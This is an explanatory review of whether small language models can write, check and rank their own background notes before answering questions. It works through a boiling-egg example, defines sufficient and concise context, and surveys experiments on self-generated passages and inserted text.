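# Can small language models tell when the context they write for themselves is enough?

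## How a small model writes and checks its own context

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Small language models have a few billion parameters and can run on a laptop or a phone, while the biggest models have hundreds of billions and run in data centres.

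No agreed size limit separates small language models from large ones. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) reports published upper limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters for a small model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) instead defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, that included most models below 10 billion parameters. From here on, "small language model" means a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

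It isn't always clear which parameters to count when describing a model's size. Google DeepMind lists the smallest model in its current Gemma 4 family at 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, or 5.1 billion with the large look-up tables that the model stores for its tokens. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement describes this model and the next size up as running completely offline on phones. Apple has one on-device model with 3 billion parameters and another with 20 billion that activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time.

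According to *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the main reasons to run a small model are that a local model has no per-token charge, has no network delay and works without a connection. The paper puts a frontier model's price at $50 per million output tokens in September 2026. A local model also lets a hospital or law firm keep its records in-house, which can be a legal matter for health data in Europe. Running locally doesn't guarantee privacy, because logging, disk security and telemetry still matter (*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, 2026).

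Small models are less capable than large ones and tend to fail on questions that need specialised knowledge or several steps of reasoning. The standard remedy is to pass such questions to a bigger model in the cloud, but a strictly local set-up doesn't have one. Alkiek and colleagues observe that the local model must then decide for itself which questions deserve more effort. This makes it attractive to have a small model write its own background notes and check them.

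### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge on the page

A model can draw an answer from its weights or from the text in its context. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines parametric knowledge as what a model learns in training and encodes in its weights. In practice, this is whatever the model can state when the prompt contains only the question.

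This store is incomplete and becomes outdated. The Gemma 4 training data stop at January 2025, and Google DeepMind warns that the models "are not knowledge bases" and may produce incorrect or outdated statements. Researchers call a model's answer a hallucination when it looks good but is factually wrong. In *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucination partly to training that rewards answers people like, whether or not they are true.

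*Beyond the Parameters* (Bansal and Agarwal, 2026) defines context as the sequence of tokens a model can see while it generates text. Its parts include instructions, the user's question, retrieved knowledge and records of earlier exchanges (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*). The only part that matters here is added context, meaning any text placed before the question to help the model answer.

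Supplied context comes from outside the model, for instance when a search program finds three encyclopedia passages and pastes them above the question. Self-written context is text that the model itself writes before answering the question.

Self-written context brings in no new information, so it isn't obvious that it should help. *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (Yu, Heyman and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rationale, which is that much of what a model holds in its parameters is only implicit. Once the model has written it into the context as text, every later token can depend on it directly. But a small model's own notes can't add facts it lacks, as a bigger model's notes could. If someone asks a Gemma 4 model about an event from the summer of 2026, drafting won't supply the facts of the event, though it may well produce a plausible false account.

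*How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) already used model-generated context to see how well a model could do with only the knowledge in its parameters and no search. The paper also noted that such text can be irrelevant or false.

Contextual and parametric knowledge are harder to tell apart when a model writes its own context. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) classifies a model's output by behaviour, counting whatever follows from the input context as contextual knowledge and everything else as parametric. Suppose a model writes a false sentence in its notes and then repeats it in its answer. This test would count the answer as contextual, even though the sentence came from the model's weights like any other hallucination. Checking that an answer agrees with its context is therefore much less useful when the model wrote the context.

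### The procedure, step by step

An ordinary script runs the procedure. The model receives prompts and returns text, and its weights stay the same throughout.

1. Give the model the question and ask for background text that would help with answering it. Repeat this a few times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, to get several different drafts.
2. Show the model the question together with one draft, and ask whether the draft is sufficient and concise: roughly, whether it holds what the answer needs and little else.
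3. If the reply is no, ask the model to revise the draft, then repeat the check. If the reply is yes, keep the draft. A limit on the number of rounds catches drafts that never pass.
4. Rank the surviving drafts by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model's token-by-token predictions fit a text, so that a low value marks text the model finds predictable. Keep the draft with the lowest value.
5. Put that draft before the question and have the model answer.

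Steps 2 and 3 form a self-reflection loop, in which a model writes text, assesses it and revises it until a stopping rule applies. The stopping rule here is mostly the model's own assessment of the text.

Published work has used methods similar to each of these parts, though usually for a different purpose. The prompt in *Knowing When to Stop* (2025) instructs a model to "determine if the context contains enough information needed to answer the question" and to reply only YES or NO. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026), a model reflects on its reasoning until it reports that it is satisfied, for at most 10 steps. *OPERA* (2026) has a model generate several candidates for the next reasoning step and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity, on the theory that the most probable continuation is also the most coherent.

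Asking whether a draft is "sufficient and concise" combines two questions, so a "no" does not show whether the draft lacks something or contains too much, and the model may cut text when it should add some. Whoever implements the recipe also has to decide whether to accept the model's "yes" or use the probability the model assigns to that word, and what to do with drafts that reach the limit without passing.

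A more awkward problem with the drafting step is that the model sees the question when it writes, so it can put an answer in the draft, and the final step may then just copy it. Yu and colleagues guarded against this in their own experiments by showing the model that wrote the explanations only the surrounding passage, never the question or the answer options. The procedure can't do the same, because the model needs the question to determine what the background should be about.

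### An egg in the mountains

The example question is whether an egg takes longer to boil high in the mountains than at the coast, and the correct answer is yes. The drafts below are illustrations and don't come from any particular model.

Suppose that one draft begins as a single sentence:

> Air pressure falls with height, so water in the mountains boils at a lower temperature.

This is true and short. Whether it is enough depends on the reader. Someone who remembers school physics will get from there to the egg without help, while a weak model might not, and the draft never mentions cooking time. Say that the model replies no. The script asks for a revision and gets this:

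> Air pressure falls with height, so water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres, compared with 100 °C at sea level. Boiling water gets no hotter than its boiling point, so an egg in the mountains sits in cooler water and takes longer to cook.

The model now replies yes, and the cool-water draft survives. Meanwhile a second draft has come out like this:

> Air pressure falls with height, so water boils more easily in the mountains. Because the water boils sooner, the egg starts cooking sooner and is ready in less time than at the coast.

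The quick-boil draft reads just as well. It is on topic and concise, and it starts with a fact and leads directly to an answer, but the answer is wrong. The mistake is to infer that the egg will be ready sooner because the water boils sooner. The water boils at a lower temperature, so the egg cooks more slowly.

A model that checks this draft for missing pieces will find none. If it replies that the context is sufficient, that is a false acceptance, because the context is not sufficient. Both drafts then go to the ranking, where the false one could easily win because its stock phrases are easier to predict than the two numbers in "about 90 °C at 3,000 metres". If it wins, the model reads it and answers that the egg takes less time.

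The same model might have answered correctly without first writing any context. If so, the procedure used several rounds of computation to turn a right answer into a wrong one with a tidy explanation attached.

### Five premises

The case for the procedure comes down to five claims about small models:

1. The model can write text that helps it answer.
2. The model uses the text in its context.
3. The model can tell whether that text is enough.
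4. Its verdict leads to better text, and to stopping at the right time.
5. Perplexity puts useful drafts above useless ones.

These are all reasonable. If a model's weights hold the physics of boiling in some form, asking for background is a sensible way to get the model to write it down before answering. The model also seems likely to use its own notes, since they should seldom conflict with what its weights already favour. But this also applies to the quick-boil draft, and a model that reliably follows its notes will answer wrongly when they are false.

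One argument for self-checking is that noticing a gap takes less knowledge than filling it. The one-sentence draft supports this argument, since a reader can notice that cooking time is missing without being able to explain it. The error in the quick-boil draft is a bad inference rather than a gap, and to catch it the model needs the same physics it failed to use while writing. So a model that can detect missing information may not be able to detect false information, and the procedure needs both abilities.

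Revision can fail even after a correct verdict. The model might rightly reject the one-sentence draft and then add an unhelpful remark about protein in eggs. It might also wrongly reject a good draft and remove the useful sentence while revising. The perplexity ranking can fail too, even when every earlier step has worked. Predictable text is often sound because training data contain many ordinary true statements, but common misconceptions and empty prose are also predictable.

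The procedure can still work if one of its premises is false. When most drafts are good, a useless judge does little harm, and a random pick among the drafts it accepts would do about as well as the ranking. The result depends almost entirely on the judge only when most drafts are bad. If the model replies yes to every draft, the procedure amounts to writing some notes, choosing the smoothest, and then answering, which could still beat answering without notes.

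A rise in final accuracy would not show that a model can judge its own context, because writing the context might produce the gain by itself. Yu and colleagues similarly object that researchers have mostly evaluated methods that insert text into a model's context in isolation and only by performance gains, which leaves open whether a method moves answers towards the truth or just changes them.

No published experiment seems to run all five steps with a small model. Researchers have mostly tested the premises one at a time, and often on something other than self-written background. The loop in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* uses ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-4o-mini to revise chains of reasoning. *OPERA* ranks reasoning steps to build training data. How far such work applies to a 3-billion-parameter model and its notes on eggs depends on whether the model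 treats its own text the way it treats other text.

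## What makes context sufficient and concise

The procedure has a model judge whether its draft is sufficient and concise, but doesn't define either word. Researchers use "sufficient" in two ways. Some mean that the text contains the information needed to answer the question, whoever reads it. Others mean that a particular model will probably answer correctly after reading it. A text can meet one standard and fail the other. Researchers developed both for context supplied to the model, not for context the model wrote itself.

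### Enough in the text

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the text-based standard. A context C is sufficient for a question Q if and only if the information in C supports some plausible answer to Q. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a running system can use it. Testing for entailment, in contrast, requires a given answer to check against the text.

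The text may spread the answer over several facts, but it must connect them. A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Ambiguity can also make a text insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Mentioning his weekend train to Marseille resolves the ambiguity.

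Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort question-context pairs by this definition, after checking that its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test pairs. With insufficient context, the strongest models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly. On MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions each require two to four linked facts, GPT-4o was right 83.4% of the time with sufficient context and 61.4% with insufficient context. The models had learned some of the answers in training. They could also guess yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, or take one needed fact from the passage and supply the rest themselves.

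The models also gave many wrong answers when they could have declined. The 115 hand-labelled pairs were deliberately difficult. When the context was insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 9.6% correctly, declined on 50.0% and answered 40.4% wrongly. Gemma 2 27B answered wrongly on 34.6% of the pairs with insufficient context and 25.4% of those with sufficient context. Having some context seems to make models less likely to decline. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no context, but only 18.6% when it had retrieved passages. The study's small model, Mistral 7B, answered 28.8% of MuSiQue questions correctly with the supplied passages, declined on 11.8% and got 59.4% wrong, though these figures cover both sufficient and insufficient passages.

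### Enough for the model

If a model answers correctly from a text that lacks the answer, it seems odd to insist that the text was not enough. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, therefore measure sufficiency by success. They call a question q together with the available evidence I an evidence state, x = (q, I), and define its success probability as

p*(x) = Pr[g(ŷ, y*) = 1].

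Here ŷ is an answer the model samples after reading x, and y* is the reference answer. The grade g is 1 if ŷ is correct and 0 if not. The estimate of p*(x) is the fraction of ten sampled answers that are correct, so seven correct answers give 0.7. With so few samples, that estimate could easily be off by 0.15.

The egg question shows how the two standards differ. The one-sentence draft contains only the fact that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. The cool-water draft adds that the egg therefore cooks more slowly, and the quick-boil draft contains the wrong conclusion that the egg is ready sooner. The success probabilities below are invented.

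| Context before the question | Text-based standard | p* for a small model | p* for a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Insufficient | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| One-sentence draft | Arguable | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Cool-water draft | Sufficient | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Quick-boil draft | Sufficient | 0.10 | 0.70 |

With a cut-off of 0.9, the one-sentence draft is enough for the large model but not for the small one. p*(x) is a matter of degree, so somebody has to choose the cut-off. For a yes-or-no question, it should be well above 0.5, which a model can reach by guessing.

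Real models differ in the same way. Li and colleagues gave identical evidence states to Qwen3.5-4B and the much larger Kimi K2.6. On medical exam cases where the model had to name the diagnosis, Qwen's average success rate was 0.44 and Kimi's was 0.71. On MuSiQue, the rates were 0.25 and 0.43. The gap nearly disappeared when the models had to choose among four abdominal diseases, with rates of 0.81 and 0.82.

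Complete evidence does not guarantee a correct answer either. One MuSiQue question asks when the party that Alaska generally supports took control of the body that sets the rules of the US House and Senate. Qwen3.5-9B had all three supporting paragraphs but answered correctly in only two of ten attempts. That context is sufficient by the text-based standard, and would be for a person, but it wasn't enough for this model to answer reliably.

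Calculating p*(x) requires the reference answer, which nobody has when a user asks a real question. Without it, a model can only predict whether it will succeed, and Li and colleagues trained models to do so.

### Relevance, usefulness and truth

A text is relevant if it is on topic. A sentence about how egg protein sets when heated is true and relevant to the egg question, but it doesn't help determine whether altitude matters.

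*LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines the utility of a passage for a model as the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy without it. In the invented table, the cool-water draft has a utility of 0.40 for the small model and 0.03 for the large one. The large model succeeds 94% of the time without a draft, so even an empty draft is sufficient for it. A high success rate after reading a draft therefore does not show that the draft helped.

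Zhang and colleagues tested four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On two of their datasets, only about half of the passages that human annotators picked as evidence were useful to a given model. Sometimes the model could already answer without the passage, and sometimes it could not use a passage that a person would find clear. On questions drawn from Google searches, Qwen3-8B answered 24.7% correctly with no passages, 67.3% with the human-picked ones, and 78.6% with passages that had each helped it individually. The researchers needed the correct answers to choose that last set of passages, so 78.6% is an upper limit that shouldn't be expected in practice.

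*Sufficient Context* explicitly allows a context to count as sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong. Models may find it harder to judge whether a context is true than whether it is useful. *Are Large Language Models Good at Utility Judgments?* (2024) found that well-instructed models could tell a useful passage from a merely relevant one, but were highly receptive to generated passages that contradicted the facts.

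### When the answer takes an inference

The table lists the one-sentence draft as "arguable" because the text-based standard does not specify how much the reader may infer. The draft passes if the reader may make the ordinary inference from boiling point to cooking time, but not if the text must state the cooking time.

*Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) shows that models can reject sufficient context or accept insufficient context. In one case, a passage describes a business grant scheme that lets local authorities keep part of the business rates. When asked about the purpose of the grant, a model judged the passage insufficient, although what the scheme does is also its purpose. In another case, a passage lists the companies that run trains in Victoria, and the question is who owns the rail lines. The paper's own method accepted the passage as sufficient by inferring that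 the operators own the track. That inference was reasonable but wrong, because the government owns the lines and the test's creators had deleted the phrase that said so.

Their method has one model propose what is missing from a passage and a second model check whether it is missing. When they told the second model to reject inferences and require explicit statements, without changing how the first proposed gaps, accuracy on the benchmark that contains the rail question rose from 57.6% to 90.2%. Much of the apparent poor judgement was a disagreement about what "sufficient" meant. The same disagreement can arise when a prompt asks a small model whether its notes are sufficient without defining the word.

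### Two parts out of three

Context can also cover only part of a question. Suppose an applicant asks a university whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough, and the reference material covers only the degree and the test. Under a yes-or-no standard this context is insufficient, but refusing to answer would withhold the two answers that the context supports.

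Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote five three-part questions and scored each part of the answers separately. Each question had six versions of the reference material, covering one, two or all three parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each of the 30 cases five times. Claude made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama on 90%.

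Some of the material made it easy to draw unsupported conclusions. One version stated that a visa applicant pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same healthcare entitlement as the main visa holder, but left out what the payment buys. A reader could easily conclude that healthcare is then free for the whole family.

Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say so wherever it fell short, and the rates dropped to 0% and 6%. One small downside was that Llama now withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover. Most of the remaining errors were overstatements, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "no". This was a pilot with cases by a single author, and a stronger judge model put the remaining rates at 2% and 9%, but the drop is too large for these limitations to matter much.

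The fix works because the reference material is separate from the model's own knowledge, but self-written context comes from that knowledge. If the model guesses the required average while writing its notes, it can follow the instruction exactly and still give the applicant a guess. A check of the notes will show all three parts covered, because the guess has already filled the gap.

### Notes that are complete and false

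The quick-boil draft meets the text-based standard because it leads to one definite answer of the right kind. The standard deliberately ignores whether the context is true, since checking that would require the correct answer, which a running system doesn't have. This is often reasonable for supplied context, because whoever chose the encyclopedia or the company handbook has already vouched for its contents, and the system only needs to check whether it retrieved the right page.

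Nobody has checked the notes a model writes for itself. They come from the same weights whose knowledge is in doubt, and a model that has learned something false will tend to write notes that support it.

A judge can assess sufficiency from the text without error and still not raise the share of notes that point to the right answer. In a hypothetical example, a small model writes notes on 100 questions. The notes point to the right answer for 60 questions and to a wrong answer for 40, and 90% of each group read as complete. The judge accepts 54 good notes and 36 bad ones, so 60% of the accepted notes are good, the same share as before the check.

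The check can still help if false notes tend to look less complete than true ones, which is possible because a model that is unsure of the physics may write something vague. But the check would then test how definite the notes are. If the model honestly wrote that the egg might take more or less time, that draft would fail, while the quick-boil draft would pass.

Model-relative sufficiency handles the case correctly, because a draft that leads the model to a wrong answer has a low p*(x), however complete it looks. It is therefore better to ask the model whether it will answer correctly after reading the draft than whether the draft is sufficient. But to answer that question, the model needs the same physics it got wrong in the draft.

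### What notes can bring out

The data processing inequality seems to rule out any benefit from notes that add no new information. This theorem states that I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t, where I(X; Y) measures how much information X carries about Y. If X is the question together with the model's weights, t(X) is the notes and Y is the correct answer, then the notes cannot carry more information about the answer than the question and weights already do. Sampling the tokens randomly doesn't change this, because the random choices carry no information about the answer.

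But the theorem puts no limit on how much computation the reader can do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which reveals as much as the plain text to a reader with unlimited computing power but is far less useful to anyone else. Writing notes can work like decryption, turning something the model could only have reached with difficulty into words it can simply read.

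*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts a model lacks from facts it holds but fails to recall. For example, a model might correctly name the club where Oasis first played when completing an article about the band, yet fail when asked which band played its first show at that club. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Letting a model think before it answered recovered 40–65% of the facts it held but could not reliably state without thinking.

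This is encouraging for self-written context, but less so for small models. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models differ from smaller ones mainly in missing fewer facts. The frontier models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 held 95–98% of the facts in the test. A small model lacks more of them, and can at best deduce or guess the missing ones from the facts it has.

Notes can also help when they fall far short of text-based sufficiency. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, collected the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned while thinking about simple factual questions, and removed any statement that gave the answer away. They then turned thinking off and gave the model the remaining facts as context. These short lists recovered most of the benefit of thinking. A strict judge would reject many of them because they leave out the answer, and so would discard useful notes.

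The same study found that invented facts in the thinking made a wrong final answer more likely. Favouring attempts whose facts were all true would have raised accuracy, but the researchers identified those attempts by having a model check every fact with a web search, which a small model running offline cannot do.

### How little is enough

Concision has to be judged relative to sufficiency, because otherwise the most concise context would always be an empty one. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) arranges the contexts for a question in four levels: unsupported, partial, minimally sufficient, and sufficient with redundant text added. A concise context is at or just above the third level. In terms of success rates, any much shorter selection of its sentences would noticeably lower p*(x).

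The definition has to refer to selections of sentences, because testing one sentence at a time gives the wrong result when a text repeats itself. *Learning What Matters* (2026) calls a block of context necessary if hiding it changes the model's answer, and points out that this test fails when context is redundant. If the notes state the boiling point twice, deleting either statement doesn't change the answer, so neither looks necessary, even though deleting both removes the fact.

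*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) defines the minimal core of a model's own reasoning as the smallest set of steps that preserves the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. The minimal core of the quick-boil draft is probably its closing claim that the egg is ready sooner.

The shortest text that meets the text-based standard is usually the answer itself. "An egg takes longer to boil in the mountains" is sufficient and very concise, but it is not background. The false sentence "An egg takes less time to boil in the mountains" meets the standard equally well. A model that followed the prompt literally would leave out the reasoning that might have exposed the mistake.

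To shorten a text safely, the model has to know which sentences the answer depends on. Li and colleagues give the case of a two-day-old boy with a blocked bowel. From the history alone, Qwen3.5-9B named the right disease in two of ten attempts. Adding an X-ray raised this to four, and adding a biopsy as well raised it to ten. Adding a physical examination made no further difference, so a concise version could leave it out. But a model that doesn't know which finding settles the diagnosis might instead cut the biopsy and keep the X-ray, which shows a dramatic obstruction but fits several diseases.

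Deleting a sentence to see whether the answer changes is also an unreliable way to tell whether the sentence is needed. Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, took passages with a known key sentence and deleted either that sentence or another of the same length. In 63–78% of cases, the answer stayed the same after either deletion. In their illustration, a US travel guide loses the line "Drive on the right". One model still answers "the right" because that is its default, while another defaults to "the left". The models in their main tests had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A small model that tests its own notes this way may mistake a key sentence for padding because it would have guessed the same answer without it.

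When a model can't tell which sentences matter, making its context more concise risks making it insufficient. If its notes have six sentences and two are essential, cutting one at random keeps both essential sentences two times out of three, but cutting three keeps both only one time in five. Adding sentences to be safe gives the model more chances to write something false. If each sentence is true with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a ten-sentence draft is entirely true only about 60% of the time.

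Even true and harmless additions to the context can make a small model less likely to answer or less confident. Sato and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer when the supplied context was sufficient and to decline when it was not. With minimally sufficient context, the model favoured answering over declining in 83% of cases. After redundant text was added, it still favoured answering and showed no large drop in confidence in only 72% of cases.

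## What added context does to a small model's answers

The first two premises of the procedure are that a small model can write text that helps it answer, and that it uses the text in its context. Researchers usually test these premises by comparing accuracy with and without the added text. A gain in accuracy is limited evidence for them, because almost any added text changes some of a model's answers, and even random changes can help a model that gets most questions wrong.

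### Writing background before answering

Some early work on self-written context, including *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (2020), dealt with commonsense questions. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (2021) showed a model a few human-written examples, each pairing a question with a helpful piece of knowledge, then had it write knowledge for new questions. Adding that knowledge to the prompt, with no further training, set records on three commonsense benchmarks.

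*Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) and *Generate rather than Retrieve* (2022) continued this line of work. The second introduced GenRead, which asks a model to write a Wikipedia-style passage instead of searching for one. According to *Evaluating Self-Generated Documents for Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024), GenRead starts with questions paired with real Wikipedia passages and groups similar pairs. For a new question, the model writes one passage per group, using a few of that group's pairs as examples. Ten passages written this way probably differ more than ten drafts from a single prompt.

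Li, Hu and colleagues tested whether this still works when the writer is a small model. They had Qwen2.5 32B answer the first 500 questions from each of four datasets. They changed only the source of the passages, and each model wrote ten per question.

| Source of the passages | Trivia | Fact-checking | Multi-step questions | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 77.2 | 32.9 | 26.8 |
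| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.6 | 73.6 | 26.0 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.8 | 78.8 | 33.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.2 | 83.8 | 39.1 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (self-written) | 56.6 | 88.8 | 37.2 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia search | 52.6 | 66.8 | 36.3 | 26.7 |

The first two columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the last two measure word overlap with a reference answer. Passages by the 3B model lowered every score. Passages by the 7B model helped slightly with fact-checking, made no difference to multi-step questions and lowered scores on the other two tasks. Only passages by the two larger models clearly raised scores, but no added text of any kind improved scores on long explanations.

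This doesn't show that a 3B model would do worse with its own passages. The 32B model knows far more than the 3B model, so reading the 3B model's passages could hurt it more. The researchers also had each model read its own passages. The 3B model then scored 33.0 on trivia and 72.4 on fact-checking, but they didn't report its scores without passages, so we can't tell whether the passages helped. With its own passages, Llama 3.1 8B did about as well on trivia as it did with Wikipedia's and at least 8 points worse on fact-checking, but they didn't report its scores without passages either.

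The results show how closely a model can follow the passages it is given. With the 3B model's passages, the 32B model scored 73.6 on fact-checking and 26.0 on multi-step questions, while the 3B model scored 72.4 and 25.1. The larger model lost nearly all of its advantage, presumably because it relied on the passages over what it had learned in training. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it described an assistant that answers from the context.

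In one example, whether the 32B model answered correctly depended on which of its own drafts it read. The question asks in which sport Sarah FitzGerald was a world champion in the 1990s, and the answer is squash. When asked for a formal, structured document, the model wrote a detailed account of her career as a rower, including a title in the mixed coxed four at the 1997 world championships, and then answered "Rowing". When asked for a formal document without headings, it wrote about squash and answered correctly.

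The number of passages also matters. On trivia, the 32B model scored 52.0 with no self-written passages, 49.6 with one, and 56.6 with ten. On fact-checking, one passage was enough to raise the score from 77.2 to 83.8. A likely reason more passages help is that the model can detect when one disagrees with the rest. The procedure keeps only one draft, so the model can't make this comparison when it answers.

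### Five kinds of inserted text

None of these comparisons includes text that carries no information, so it is hard to know how much of a gain comes from what the notes say. Yu and colleagues included such text in a comparison in October 2026, using seven models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and three datasets. MedQA contains medical exam questions that describe a patient. The second takes history, law and medicine questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. The third, DRUID, asks whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. In all three, the question comes with a passage of about six or seven sentences that doesn't state the answer.

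They inserted five kinds of text into these passages:

- Blank: a run of spaces as long as the preceding sentence, which gives the model more computation and nothing to read.
- Repeat: an exact copy of the preceding sentence.
- Paraphrase: the same sentence in other words, by GPT-5.4-Mini.
- Self-explanation: one sentence of additional knowledge, by the model that will answer.
- Teacher-explanation: one sentence of additional knowledge, by GPT-5.4-Mini.

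In each test, the researchers inserted one text after one sentence of the passage. They repeated this for every sentence and averaged the results. The writer of an explanation never saw the question, so it couldn't pick out the point that most needed explaining.

Even so, an explanation can lean towards an answer. In one law question, a motorcyclist who has hit a child tells the mother that his insurer will cover the medical bills, and the model must decide whether a court would admit his statement as evidence. In its self-explanation, the model calls the mother's testimony "crucial in establishing the man's admission of liability", which comes close to endorsing one of the four options. GPT-5.4-Mini explains only that the mother takes the witness stand and describes the conversation.

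The table gives accuracy on MedQA in per cent. "Corrected" is the percentage of tests in which a self-explanation turned a wrong answer into a right one, and "broken" is the reverse.

| Model | No insertion | Blank | Self-explanation | Corrected | Broken | Teacher-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 21.2 | 24.7 | 24.9 | 18.4 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.9 | 47.6 | 49.6 | 10.1 | 13.4 | 54.9 |
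| Gemma 3 4B | 45.7 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 55.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 40.6 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 9.4 | 13.7 | 52.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.0 | 67.7 | 69.5 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 73.4 | 73.4 | 73.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 76.8 |

Self-explanations raised accuracy for five models by 0.3 to 3.7 points, but lowered it by 3.3 points for Llama 3.2 3B and by 4.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The share of answers that switched between right and wrong was much larger than these net changes. For example, Gemma 3 4B gained 2.4 points because its explanations corrected 8.7% of answers and turned 6.2% from right to wrong.

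OLMo 2 1B gained more from its own explanations than any other model did, but it gained almost as much from the spaces inserted in the blank column. The two Llama models did worse with their own explanations than with no insertion, and worse still with spaces. The interruption seems to have hurt them, and the content of the explanations seems to have made up for part of the loss. On MedQA, all seven models did better with their own explanations than with spaces, by 0.2 to 3.0 points. This is some evidence that self-written text helps through its content.

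The effect was weaker on MMLU and DRUID. Self-explanations changed the five smaller models' scores by between −0.7 and +1.2 points, except that Olmo 3 7B lost 3.8 points on DRUID.

### Separating guidance from disturbance

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 30 right. A meaningless insertion then flips a tenth of the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones. Seven wrong answers become right and three right answers become wrong, so accuracy rises by four points. Repeating the experiment won't show that the gain is spurious, because the same insertion flips the same answers each time. Yu and colleagues call such changes undirected perturbations, and they designed a sign-randomisation test to distinguish them from real guidance.

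1. For each question, take the log-probability the model gives the correct option and subtract that of the strongest wrong option. The result is the margin m, which is positive when the model answers correctly.
2. Insert the text and measure the margin again. Call the change Δ.
3. Keep the size of each change but pick its direction by a coin toss, so that the new margin is m + σΔ, where σ is +1 or −1.
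4. Count how many answers these randomised changes correct and how many they break. Repeat 1,000 times to get a 95% range for each count.
5. The insertion passes if it really corrected more answers than the top of the first range, and broke no more than the top of the second.

For example, a question might start with a margin of −0.4, and a helpful insertion might add 0.6. The margin is then +0.2, so the answer is right. If the insertion subtracted 0.6 instead, the margin would be −1.0 and the answer would stay wrong. Choosing the sign by coin toss therefore corrects the answer half the time. An insertion that steers the model towards the truth should do better than the coin toss across many questions.

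Self-explanations passed in 6 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, teacher-explanations in 8, blanks and repeats in 4 each, and paraphrases in 2. Among the five models with up to 8 billion parameters, self-explanations passed in 4 of 15 combinations, as often as blanks, and teacher-explanations passed in 5.

Text that fails the test can still be useful. The largest gain in the study failed. GPT-5.4-Mini's explanations took Gemma 3 4B from 45.7% to 55.0% on MedQA, correcting 14.1% of answers and breaking 4.7%. They failed because the top of the random range for broken answers was 3.8%. But random signs would have produced an average net gain of about 4.7 points, half of what the explanations achieved, and most people choosing a method would accept the extra broken answers for the larger gain.

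Self-written text does worse in the same comparison. If the signs of its effects were random, Gemma 3 4B would still have gained about 1.7 of the 2.4 points it gained from its own explanations, and Olmo 3 7B about 1.9 of 2.4. So a random disturbance of the same size would have given these models most of the apparent benefit.

A pass also doesn't prove much on its own. Spaces passed four times, even though they contain no information about medicine or law. This may be partly because the test uses a separate coin toss for each position in a passage, while insertions at different places in the same passage often have the same effect. That would make the random ranges too narrow and passing too easy.

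The answers that changed were mostly ones where the margin was already close to zero, meaning the model had been unsure. On MedQA, insertions that could correct an answer from at least one position did so at about 55% of positions, and those that could break an answer did so at 57%. None of ten features of the sentence, including its length, readability and overlap with the question, predicted the successful positions noticeably better than chance. Putting the text last, directly before the question, was mostly no better than putting it elsewhere.

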